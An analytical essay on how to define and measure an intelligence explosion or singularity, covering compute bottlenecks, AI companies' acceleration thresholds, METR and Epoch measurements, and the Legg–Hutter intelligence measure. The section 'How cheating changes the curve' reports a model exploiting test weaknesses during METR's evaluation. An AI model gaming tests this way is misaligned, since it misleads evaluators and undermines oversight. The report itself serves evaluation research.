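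*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies how far research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for instance by designing smaller and better experiments. When it is below 1, computing power eventually sets a limit on progress, however much research labour is added.

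Their model makes the condition for an explosion precise. Let *A* be the quality of a company's algorithms, *K* its computing power for research and *L* its research labour. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *θAᵠF*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*,

where *θ* sets the overall productivity of research and *F* combines computing power and labour into a single measure of effort. The exponent *φ* shows whether further improvements become easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, with 1 as the dividing line. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts.

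If the elasticity is above 1, algorithms improve explosively when *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1. When *φ* is below 1, this is the same as requiring *r*, which equals *λ*/(1 − *φ*), to be greater than 1. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires *φ* to be greater than 1. Proportional improvements would then become easier to find as the field advanced, so a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

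The estimate of the elasticity uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. A company that responds by buying far more computing power per researcher is treating the two as substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, because AI models have become much larger and a realistic experiment now needs more computing power. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model rules out negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without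 extra experiments.

Data from the same companies and years therefore suggest that an explosion is plausible under one assumption and implausible under the other, and they can't show which assumption is right. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate in particular.

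The first estimate is not very secure either. It drops to 0.89 when computing prices are calculated another way. The paper describes this result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that separates a possible explosion from a bottleneck. The margin of error includes 1, so this check doesn't show that there is a bottleneck, only that the case against one depends on how the chips were priced.

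Chan and colleagues find the evidence on computing power mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, although researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments. Better research might improve those predictions and reduce the need for large experiments. Training data could also run short, because the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. A shortage of data may slow AI research less than biology, because an AI agent can quickly test a change to a program and learn from the result.

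### Loops that fizzle out

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains "quickly fizzle out". Recursive self-improvement in this sense has already begun, since companies use AI to write code for new AI systems. Sceptics and believers can therefore agree that it exists and still disagree about how strong it is. Its start doesn't establish that an explosion has begun, because that depends on its strength.

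Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, then asks what it would take for capability to approach infinity at a finite date. Most recent models, including the simple version of *r* above, treat improvement as continuous. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute to the next. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*.

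Suppose that each round takes three months, about the length of a long training run today. Capability starts at 1, and each round adds the square of the current level. Capability is then 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 after the first four rounds, and about 3.3 million after the fifth, at 15 months. It never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds can take place before any given date. The corresponding equation in a continuous model would produce a singularity, with capability becoming infinite in a finite time.

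Ord proves that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. How much each generation adds hardly matters, provided that the total grows without limit. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero.

His result is a problem for a definition that requires a mathematical singularity, but it doesn't affect Chan and colleagues' definition. A three-million-fold rise in 15 months would compress years of progress into months by any reasonable standard.

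Ord also observes that many models of an intelligence explosion contain no rise in intelligence. In these models, AI already matches human researchers and then becomes more efficient, so the same computers can run more copies. He calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more. But such a model can show AI research speeding up without showing that any system will have an idea that a human researcher couldn't have had.

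### Company thresholds

AI companies have put speed-ups of this kind into their safety policies as signs that a model needs stricter precautions. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which a model could cross by enabling as much progress in one year as the field had made in an average two years between 2018 and 2024. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes the current wording as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

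The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a category for AI self-improvement. One sign of the highest level, "critical", is that the company makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Another is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

These thresholds are much more definite than "years into months", but they differ from each other. A company whose research became three times as fast would cross a twofold threshold but not a fivefold one. Neither number marks a natural point at which an explosion begins. A company has to choose a threshold low enough to leave time for precautions, which is a sensible way to set a warning.

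The phrase "attributable to AI" is necessary, because otherwise a company could cross the threshold by hiring more people. It is also the hardest part to check. Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast as before, in a year when it has also tripled its computing power and hired hundreds of researchers. To work out what AI contributed, someone has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without it. The most reliable way would be to have some teams work without AI and compare their results with those of the other teams, but a company trying to stay ahead of competitors has little reason to slow down part of its staff.

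A doubling of the pace also doesn't show that progress is feeding on itself. AI assistants might make every researcher twice as productive and then bring no further gains, yet the company would stay above a twofold threshold forever. With full automation and an *r* of 1.2, by contrast, the pace would double after six doublings of capability and then keep rising. An observer would need to measure the pace several times to tell these cases apart, because only later measurements would show whether it was still increasing.

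### What the measurements show

Anthropic rates its research and development work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. Its AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues explain that AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the results. On more than 90% of the work, AI at least "collaborates", meaning it does large parts under close human direction. Anthropic has noted that its own models made the ratings.

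Other figures suggest the same. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, according to Chan and colleagues. Pistillo and colleagues give a later figure of over 90%, and also report that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 working days of AI effort for each working day of human effort. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

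All these figures measure how much of the work AI does, but the definition concerns how fast AI improves. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here. If writing code takes up 40% of a research project, automating all of it makes the project only about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. The extra code may also be of little use. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such metrics favour quantity over quality and that their relationship to research progress is uncertain.

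But the same arithmetic can produce sudden jumps late in the process. Anthropic reports that Claude spends around 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. If people could safely stop giving that input, the sessions would finish in around a fifth of the time. They could stop if they only click "approve", which adds nothing but delay, but a person who notices that an experiment is pointless may save a month of work.

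The most direct measurement comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR found Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems are likely contributing to this. This is the closest thing yet to outside evidence of a twofold speed-up, but it covers only well-specified tasks, and a likely contribution from AI falls short of showing that the acceleration is attributable to AI. Most of the decisive evidence was also redacted from the assessment, so other researchers can't check it properly.

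Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress, which implies that it did not think it had done so yet. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude, relying on *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a July 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, that productivity gains from automation have not reached the level needed for the feedback loop to trigger an explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

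Taken together, this is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but weak evidence about how much further the speed-up will go. Almost all of it comes from companies that choose what to publish and have a commercial interest in seeming to be ahead. That isn't enough reason to dismiss it, because a rise from under 1% to 26% in half a year is so large that most of it would remain even if the ratings contained considerable errors.

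### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview and spoke to the 25 who accepted, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

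The interviewees disagreed about what would follow. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, such as limits on computing power or data. One researcher who had left a leading company suggested that people there had become confident because they had watched objections fail year after year. Sceptics said that companies dependent on investors have an incentive to exaggerate.

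The study is useful for its arguments, but its numbers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. People who find the topic important were probably more likely to agree to an interview, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before the rapid automation of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

The study defined an intelligence explosion for interviewees as a process in which AI develops better AI, "faster and better than the last time", leading to exponential growth. But if each step is both larger and quicker than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Someone who expected steady exponential progress and someone who expected a runaway process could therefore both have accepted this definition.

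Similarly, Field and colleagues described automated research systems as those "able to meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models. Their original definition required a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. They loosened it to avoid steering the interviewees, but a good coding assistant meets the looser version. Some interviewees may therefore have been worrying about a system that replaces all researchers, while others had in mind one that helps them.

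One interviewee, a forecaster, said that the more concrete a threshold for regulators is, the more it becomes "decoupled" from the abstract risk that people worry about. A company's score on a particular test is easy to verify, but it could give a false alarm or miss a real intelligence explosion.

### Better tools and unknown consequences

A low threshold makes the definition trivial. Axios's *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the singularity as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". Whitfill and Wu report that in 2025 AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind, found improvements that shortened the training of language models by 1%. This fits Axios's description of the singularity. Chan and colleagues point out that such feedback is much older than AI agents, since engineers have long used better computer chips to run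 better tools for designing chips.

A higher threshold solves this problem. A definition could require a tenfold speed-up, caused mainly by AI and lasting at least a year. That would exclude ordinary progress, because no ordinary tool has ever made a whole field of research ten times as fast within two years, and sceptics and believers can disagree about whether AI will. Auditors could also check, at least roughly, whether the speed-up had happened if companies gave them the records.

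But meeting such a threshold, however high, would not imply any change outside the laboratory. Seventeen of the 25 researchers in the interview study expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. A company might make ten years of progress in one year and use all of it to build better models, while hospitals, farms and parliaments carried on as before. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems superior to people in general might not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

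Defenders can reply that consequences are a separate question. Seismologists measure an earthquake's magnitude separately from the damage it causes, which lets engineers study how damage depends on building methods. Similarly, Chan and colleagues first define an intelligence explosion and then discuss what it might do, including earlier medical cures, a loss of human control over AI and a dangerous concentration of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, forecasts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, and focuses on the resulting challenges.

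The reply works well for "intelligence explosion", which names a process, but less well for "singularity", which people use for a transformation of human affairs. An earthquake in an empty desert is still an earthquake, but a tenfold speed-up in AI research that changed nothing else would not be what Ulam, Vinge or Kurzweil meant. Defining the singularity by the measured speed-up would therefore require a second condition about its effects, and an AI laboratory's records would not be enough to test that condition.

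## Is there one quantity that could explode?

The definitions first differ on whether a singularity requires some quantity to grow. Good's intelligence explosion and a tenfold speed-up in AI research both involve such growth, but Vinge's singularity requires only minds greater than ours, and Roden's disconnection requires only technology that no longer depends on people. Thorstad holds that every singularity hypothesis must begin by specifying a quantity, and chooses the general intelligence of artificial agents. But nobody can tell whether intelligence is exploding without a scale on which the size of an increase is meaningful.

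### What "twice as intelligent" requires

On an *ordinal scale*, numbers give only an order, like finishing positions in a race, where the runner in second place may be one second or one hour behind the winner. On an *interval scale*, differences also have meaning. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. On a *ratio scale*, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank in any unit.

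"Twice as intelligent" makes sense only on a ratio scale. So does exponential growth, because a percentage increase depends on where zero is. Accelerating growth, where each year's gain is larger than the last, requires at least an interval scale. Good's claim that each machine designs a better one requires only that machines can be ranked.

Suppose engineers build four systems, one a year, and a tester scores them 1, 2, 4 and 8. A second tester reports the base-2 logarithm of each score, and a third reports 1 minus 1/*x*, where *x* is the original score.

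| System | Original score | Logarithm | 1 − 1/*x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 8 | 3 | 0.875 |

All three testers rank the systems identically. But growth is explosive on the first scale, steady on the second, and slows on the third as scores approach a limit of 1. If the test establishes only the order of the systems, none of these descriptions is more accurate than the others. Chalmers used intuition to rule out bad scales, but it isn't enough to choose between these three.

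Intelligence tests for people don't solve the problem. Test designers convert a person's rank among others of the same age into a score with an average of 100, so someone with an IQ of 140 ranks far above someone with 70 but doesn't have twice as much of anything. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) proposes a "metric", but it is the probability that general AI will come about, not a measurement of intelligence. Lara and colleagues calculated that probability, 83%, from probabilities they themselves assigned.

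### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that applies to any agent, human or not. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*), added up over every *μ* in *E*.

The symbols have the following meanings:

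- *π* is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
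- Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one simple environment, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses "one" is right half the time, and no agent can do better. If they are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Intelligence tests reward people for preferring the simple rule, and the weighting does the same for agents.

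A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. If their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An agent with expected rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.05, which is 0.6. A perfect agent, with a reward of 1 in each, scores 0.875.

The real measure adds up results from infinitely many environments, but its total can't exceed 1 either, however good machines become. The reward in any environment is at most 1, so no environment can contribute more than its weight. The weights add up to no more than 1 because, on the reference machine, no valid program is the beginning of a longer one. Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular program of *k* bits is 2^(−*k*), and no series of tosses can produce two different programs. The chances therefore can't add up to more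 than 1, and neither can the weights.

The proof depends on limiting the reward, because a single environment with unlimited reward could make the sum infinite. Other versions of the measure limit reward differently. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) keeps each reward between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight so that their sum stays finite. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also allows punishments and keeps totals between −1 and 1.

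Legg and Hutter limited each environment's total reward to 1 so that they wouldn't have to choose a discount rate, which sets how much early rewards count compared with late ones. That choice can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose that one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to about 900. The limit builds the weighting of early and late rewards into the environments instead. The ceiling therefore results from the scoring method, not from evidence about minds.

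### Can a bounded quantity explode?

Hutter writes in his 2012 paper that, at face value, the existence of a maximum score makes an intelligence explosion impossible. That score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but better and better machines could approach its score.

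He illustrates this with a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe. The best strategy there never loses, and nothing can play more intelligently. Players could become a million times faster without becoming more intelligent. A world of chess also has a best strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but this takes so much computation that players can only get closer to it.

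Hutter then imagines chess programs whose intelligence rises steadily from 0 towards the perfect score of 1, so that the best program at time *t* has intelligence *t*. On this scale, there is no explosion. But if we measure the same programs, playing the same games, by 1/(1 − *t*), the score is 2 at *t* = 0.5, 10 at *t* = 0.9 and 1,000 at *t* = 0.999, and it goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5.

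In the example, there is a best possible player on every scale, because that depends only on how the players are ordered. Whether that player's score is finite depends on the scale, and a different scale can make it infinite. So the Legg–Hutter measure alone can't rule out an intelligence explosion.

Hutter writes that the existence of a maximally intelligent agent "appears to imply" an upper bound on intelligence, but that this is "not necessarily so". In a society of agents close to AIXI, a minute difference in measured intelligence might decide which of them survives or gains power, so a tiny rise could have enormous effects.

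He also doesn't know where people are on the scale. If they scored 0.5, no machine could score more than twice as much, but if they scored 0.000001, the scale would leave room for a score nearly a million times as high. Hutter doubts people are near the top but can't rule it out. He thinks machines could perform better than people on an even wider range of problems, and that it is unclear whether the result would deserve the name "intelligence explosion".

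Trying to settle the matter by measurement raises further difficulties. *K* isn't computable, so people can only approximate the scores. The scores also depend on the reference machine, and *Universal Agent Mixtures* calls the choice "highly nontrivial". Legg and Hutter point out that changing to another machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight about a thousandfold. The choice of machine can even change the ranking. If chess has a short program on one machine and a long one on another, a chess specialist might outrank a linguist on the first and rank below the linguist on the second. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion of using the reference machine with the fewest internal states, which would settle the choice by convention.

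*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. It proposes replacing numerical scores with a vote among environments. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, and the combined votes determine which agent is more intelligent. This is a reasonable way to compare two agents, but it ranks them without measuring how far apart they are, so it can't distinguish an explosion from steady progress.

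The measure also ignores speed. It counts turns, not seconds, so a machine that takes a year over each action scores the same as one that makes identical choices in a millisecond. This fits Hutter's argument that speed and intelligence are different things, but it makes the measure poorly suited to a definition based on the pace of research. A laboratory that ran the same AI researchers a thousand times faster would produce far more research without changing their score.

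### A straight line and a doubling curve

Researchers who track AI progress measure performance on tasks instead, and two of the best-known measures seem to show progress following different curves. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number, its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Since 2024 the best score has risen in roughly a straight line, by 14 to 16 points a year.

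METR, an evaluation organisation, measures the *time horizon* of AI systems. It gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A system's horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's update of January 2026, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

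Epoch's measure therefore rises by constant steps and METR's by constant multiples, like the logarithm and the original score in the table of four systems. Much of this difference comes from how each organisation calculates its number. Epoch's statistical model places systems and benchmarks on the same scale and assumes that each extra point multiplies a system's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, similar to Elo ratings in chess. METR also relates the odds of success to difficulty, but it measures difficulty by the logarithm of the time people need for a task, then reports the result in minutes.

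The straight line of the index and the doubling curve of the horizon may well describe the same progress. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the horizon grew 61-fold, or almost six doublings. These published figures suggest a rate of about four points per doubling. At that rate, 15 points a year would correspond to a doubling every three to four months, close to what METR and the others found. Two models are too few to establish an exact rate. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth, but this hardly changes the result.

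Neither is a unit of intelligence. The index is an interval scale at best, because its zero is arbitrary. GPT-5's score of 150 is 19% higher than GPT-4's 125.8, but that does not mean GPT-5 was 19% more capable. Rates of change can still be compared, as Epoch does when it reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Minutes form a ratio scale, so a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon, but a system with twice the horizon need not be twice as intelligent.

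For example, if a system fails at random, with a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 6.6 hours. Reducing the chance of a mistake to 1% raises this horizon to 69 hours, and reducing it to 0.1% raises it to 693. The horizon grows about tenfold each time, while hourly reliability rises by smaller and smaller amounts, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. A system that never made a fatal mistake would have an infinite horizon, even if it were only a careful but unimaginative worker. Hutter's chess example works the same way, with a transformed score instead of hours.

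An accelerating feedback loop would still show up on both measures. Epoch's line would bend upwards, and METR's doubling times would shrink. Both changes happened around 2024, when METR's doubling time fell below its figure of about 196 days for the whole period from 2019. But progress on Epoch's index has been steady since then, and neither curve shows what caused the earlier change.

### How cheating changes the curve

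METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much such a curve depends on scoring decisions. The model sometimes cheated, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of solving the problem. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored these attempts.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. That many doublings would take over a year at METR's January rate and about a year and a half at the slower rate. Someone could therefore use the same experiment to draw a graph showing that progress had stalled or that it had exploded.

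Treating cheating as failure is right if the measure is meant to show whether the system can do the work a user wants. But finding an unintended way to get a high score can require considerable ability, and a measure that ignores that ability may underestimate what the system can do. The choice depends on the measure's purpose, so better statistics wouldn't settle it.

METR described its June figures as not robust, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because its current suite has too few long tasks. It doesn't seem to have published a horizon for any later model. Epoch's newer figure for GPT-6 Astra is on trend, but it doesn't resolve the question about GPT-5.6 Sol, because it measures a different model with a different method. One of the two measures can therefore no longer show whether growth is accelerating, at a time when AI research is becoming more automated.

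### The case against a single ladder

These measures assume that systems can be ranked on a single scale. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology at the University of Sydney, reject this assumption in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). "There is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", they write. AI can draft a contract or explain a diagnosis better than nearly anyone, but is hopeless at some tasks that any child can do. They argue that human intelligence is inseparable from having a living body with needs, and that a person learns continuously by acting in the world, whereas a language model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask which of the two is more intelligent.

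People and machines work differently, but that doesn't settle whether we can compare them. Horses and steam engines have almost nothing in common inside, yet engineers compared them in horsepower because both could lift a load to a given height in a given time. Riemer and Peter compare people and AI in the same way when they write that AI vastly exceeds us at some tasks. Their stronger point is that results differ from task to task, so there is no obvious way to combine them into one total.

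Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't require a single measure of intelligence. A machine that is better than every person at every intellectual activity is more intelligent on any reasonable way of combining those activities. The child's tasks show that no machine has achieved this yet, but not that none can. A single measure matters more for the explosion that is supposed to follow, because "far above" and "ever faster" refer to the size of differences in intelligence.

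*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum essay on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds this problem in his account of how an explosion would unfold. Bostrom's equation sets the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equal to the effort put into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. This requires intelligence to be a single variable. But when Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be good at designing AI, he uses the word to mean the ability to perform nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can. Intelligence in that sense may be a collection of separate skills, with no single number to put into the equation. According to the essay, a fast rise is likely if intelligence is a single number, and wide-ranging powers are likely if it is a collection of skills, but neither definition makes both likely.

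A commenter replied that the single number is a distraction, because an AI could improve several variables at once. This is mathematically correct. Let *x* be skill at writing code and *y* skill at choosing experiments, and suppose that each grows in proportion to the other, so that d*x*/d*t* = *ky* and d*y*/d*t* = *kx*. Both then grow exponentially, even though they are not combined into one quantity. But research that needs both skills may improve only as fast as the slower one. Similarly, a rise in one of Chalmers's capacities G and H may do little to increase the other.

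### The slowdown hypothesis

The cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti went further in 2012 and argued that research on human-like AI would slow down. They treat general intelligence as a set of elementary processes and score a system on each one from 0 (absolutely dull) to 1 (fully intelligent). The system's distance from the goal is the sum of its shortfalls from 1. In their model, continued research steadily reduces the shortfalls on the processes researchers already study.

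But nobody has the full list. Researchers haven't begun to study some of the processes on it, and each new one they discover will need its own research, including on how it interacts with the others. Suppose researchers know ten processes and the best system averages 0.9 on them, so it seems to be 90% of the way to general intelligence. If they then discover ten more, on which it averages 0.2, its overall average falls to 0.55.

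This explains why people repeatedly think that human-level AI is closer than it is, but it is weaker evidence of a slowdown. The average in the example fell because researchers found that their earlier estimate was too high, not because the system got worse. The scale also has a maximum of 1 for each process, so progress on a fixed list of processes must eventually slow as systems approach that maximum. The scale can therefore show what a system lacks compared with a human-like mind, but it can't show an explosion beyond that level.

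Yudkowsky pointed out in reply that natural selection took far less time to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern people than it had taken to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*. It did not take a hundred times as long. He also objected that a model leaves out what is new about self-improvement if it omits the feedback from better AI to better AI designers.

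Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument also relies on a scale. It counts against diminishing returns only if the later step was comparable in size to the earlier one, and someone who counts new kinds of neurons or senses might say it was much smaller. He would presumably judge the steps by their effects, since modern people build cities and *Australopithecus* did not. That is sensible, but it measures change in the world, from which he infers intelligence.

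### Correlated scores and practical units

There are two good replies to the claim that intelligence has no single scale. One is that scores on different mental tests are correlated. Legg and Hutter describe the *g-factor*, a statistical measure of what people's scores on many tests have in common. Psychologists commonly place it at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it, so a person can be generally able and also have an exceptional musical sense. AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Otherwise, Epoch's single index would be a poor summary of so many benchmarks.

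The correlation might not hold during an explosion, though. Companies have improved their models by using more computing power and more varied data, which raises many scores together. An AI system trying to improve itself might concentrate on AI research and neglect other abilities. Legg and Hutter warn that if someone changed the rules of chess, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. A strong correlation also only lets us rank systems along one line. It provides no unit for measuring whether the next step is larger than the last.

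The other reply is to base the scale on something that already has a unit, such as time, money or research output. We could measure the hours of skilled human work a system replaces, the cost of obtaining a given result, or the number of times a laboratory doubles the efficiency of its software in a year. The feedback parameter *r* uses the last of these and doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

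Each anchor has limits. Human working time cannot measure tasks that no person could finish, which are the tasks that would distinguish a superintelligence from a fast assistant. Costs fall when electricity gets cheaper, even if no system has improved. Research output depends on whether we count results or judge their quality. But these are ordinary measurement problems, which economists also face when they measure a hospital's output.

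### Evidence that would decide

The correlation between benchmarks can't by itself show that there is one underlying capacity, because larger budgets could have raised many separate skills at once. To separate the two explanations, a laboratory could train one copy of a model heavily on AI research only, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on unrelated work such as medical diagnosis, negotiation and the design of physical experiments. If the trained copy improved at everything, a single capacity would be a good approximation. If it improved only at AI research, or got worse at the rest, Riemer and Peter would be largely right, and we could infer little about other abilities from a rise in research ability.

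Researchers could also use existing benchmarks to place every system on a single scale, then test whether that scale predicts results on tasks the systems weren't trained for. Accurate predictions would favour a common capacity. Frequent failures on new kinds of tasks, even by systems with near-perfect scores on the old ones, would support Plebe and Perconti's picture of a list that keeps growing.

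The anchored measures could settle the separate question of whether anything is exploding, if they agreed. An explosion that appeared on only one scale would be an artefact of that scale. If the time that AI systems save, the cost of a fixed piece of research and the efficiency of new software all began to improve at an accelerating rate within the same year or two, it would be hard to attribute the acceleration to the choice of units. If METR's doubling times shrank while research costs and software efficiency continued on their old trends, the most likely explanation would be that AI systems had become better at METR's tasks.

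## Does greater intelligence make the future indescribable?

Definitions of the singularity also disagree about whether anyone today can describe the world that would follow it. A tenfold speed-up in AI research leaves that world open to ordinary forecasting. Vinge, by contrast, wrote of an opaque wall across the future, and many of his readers took him to mean that nobody can say anything about the other side. Someone who says this may be making any of three claims:

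- The future is *unpredictable* if nobody can say in advance which outcome will happen.
- It is *incomprehensible* if people could not understand it even after someone had shown it to them and tried to explain it.
- It is *inexpressible* if no human language could state the facts about it.

People often move from one claim to the next without the extra premise each step needs. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so twelve bounces multiply it by about 244 million. An error the width of an atom then grows to about two centimetres, roughly the size of the disks, and nobody can predict the path beyond that point. Yet anyone who watches a recording can see what the ball did. The path would be incomprehensible only if forecasts failed because people lacked the concepts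 to follow it.

People can also easily express some things they don't understand, so something incomprehensible isn't necessarily inexpressible. For example, computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, and one forced win takes more than 500 moves. Anyone can write the moves down in ordinary notation, but grandmasters can't explain what most of them are for.

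People can also sometimes predict the effects of something they don't understand. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century. They wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know the physics. But if someone they trusted told them what it was for, they could correctly predict that it would make the house cooler.

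### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that believing Garry Kasparov is a highly intelligent chess player means expecting him to win. A draw or a loss would be evidence against that belief. The belief doesn't let Yudkowsky predict Kasparov's moves. He would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster, because in both cases he would guess the move that he himself thought was best.

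A visitor to an unfamiliar city is in the same position when a friend drives them to the airport. The visitor can't predict the car's next turn, but can confidently predict that it will end up at the airport.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows that such a forecast doesn't come from forecasts of the individual moves. In its example, a weak player assigns a probability to every legal move before each turn by the chess computer Deep Blue. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random with those probabilities. The player's predictions for any single turn are the same for both programs, but the player expects Deep Blue to be much harder to beat.

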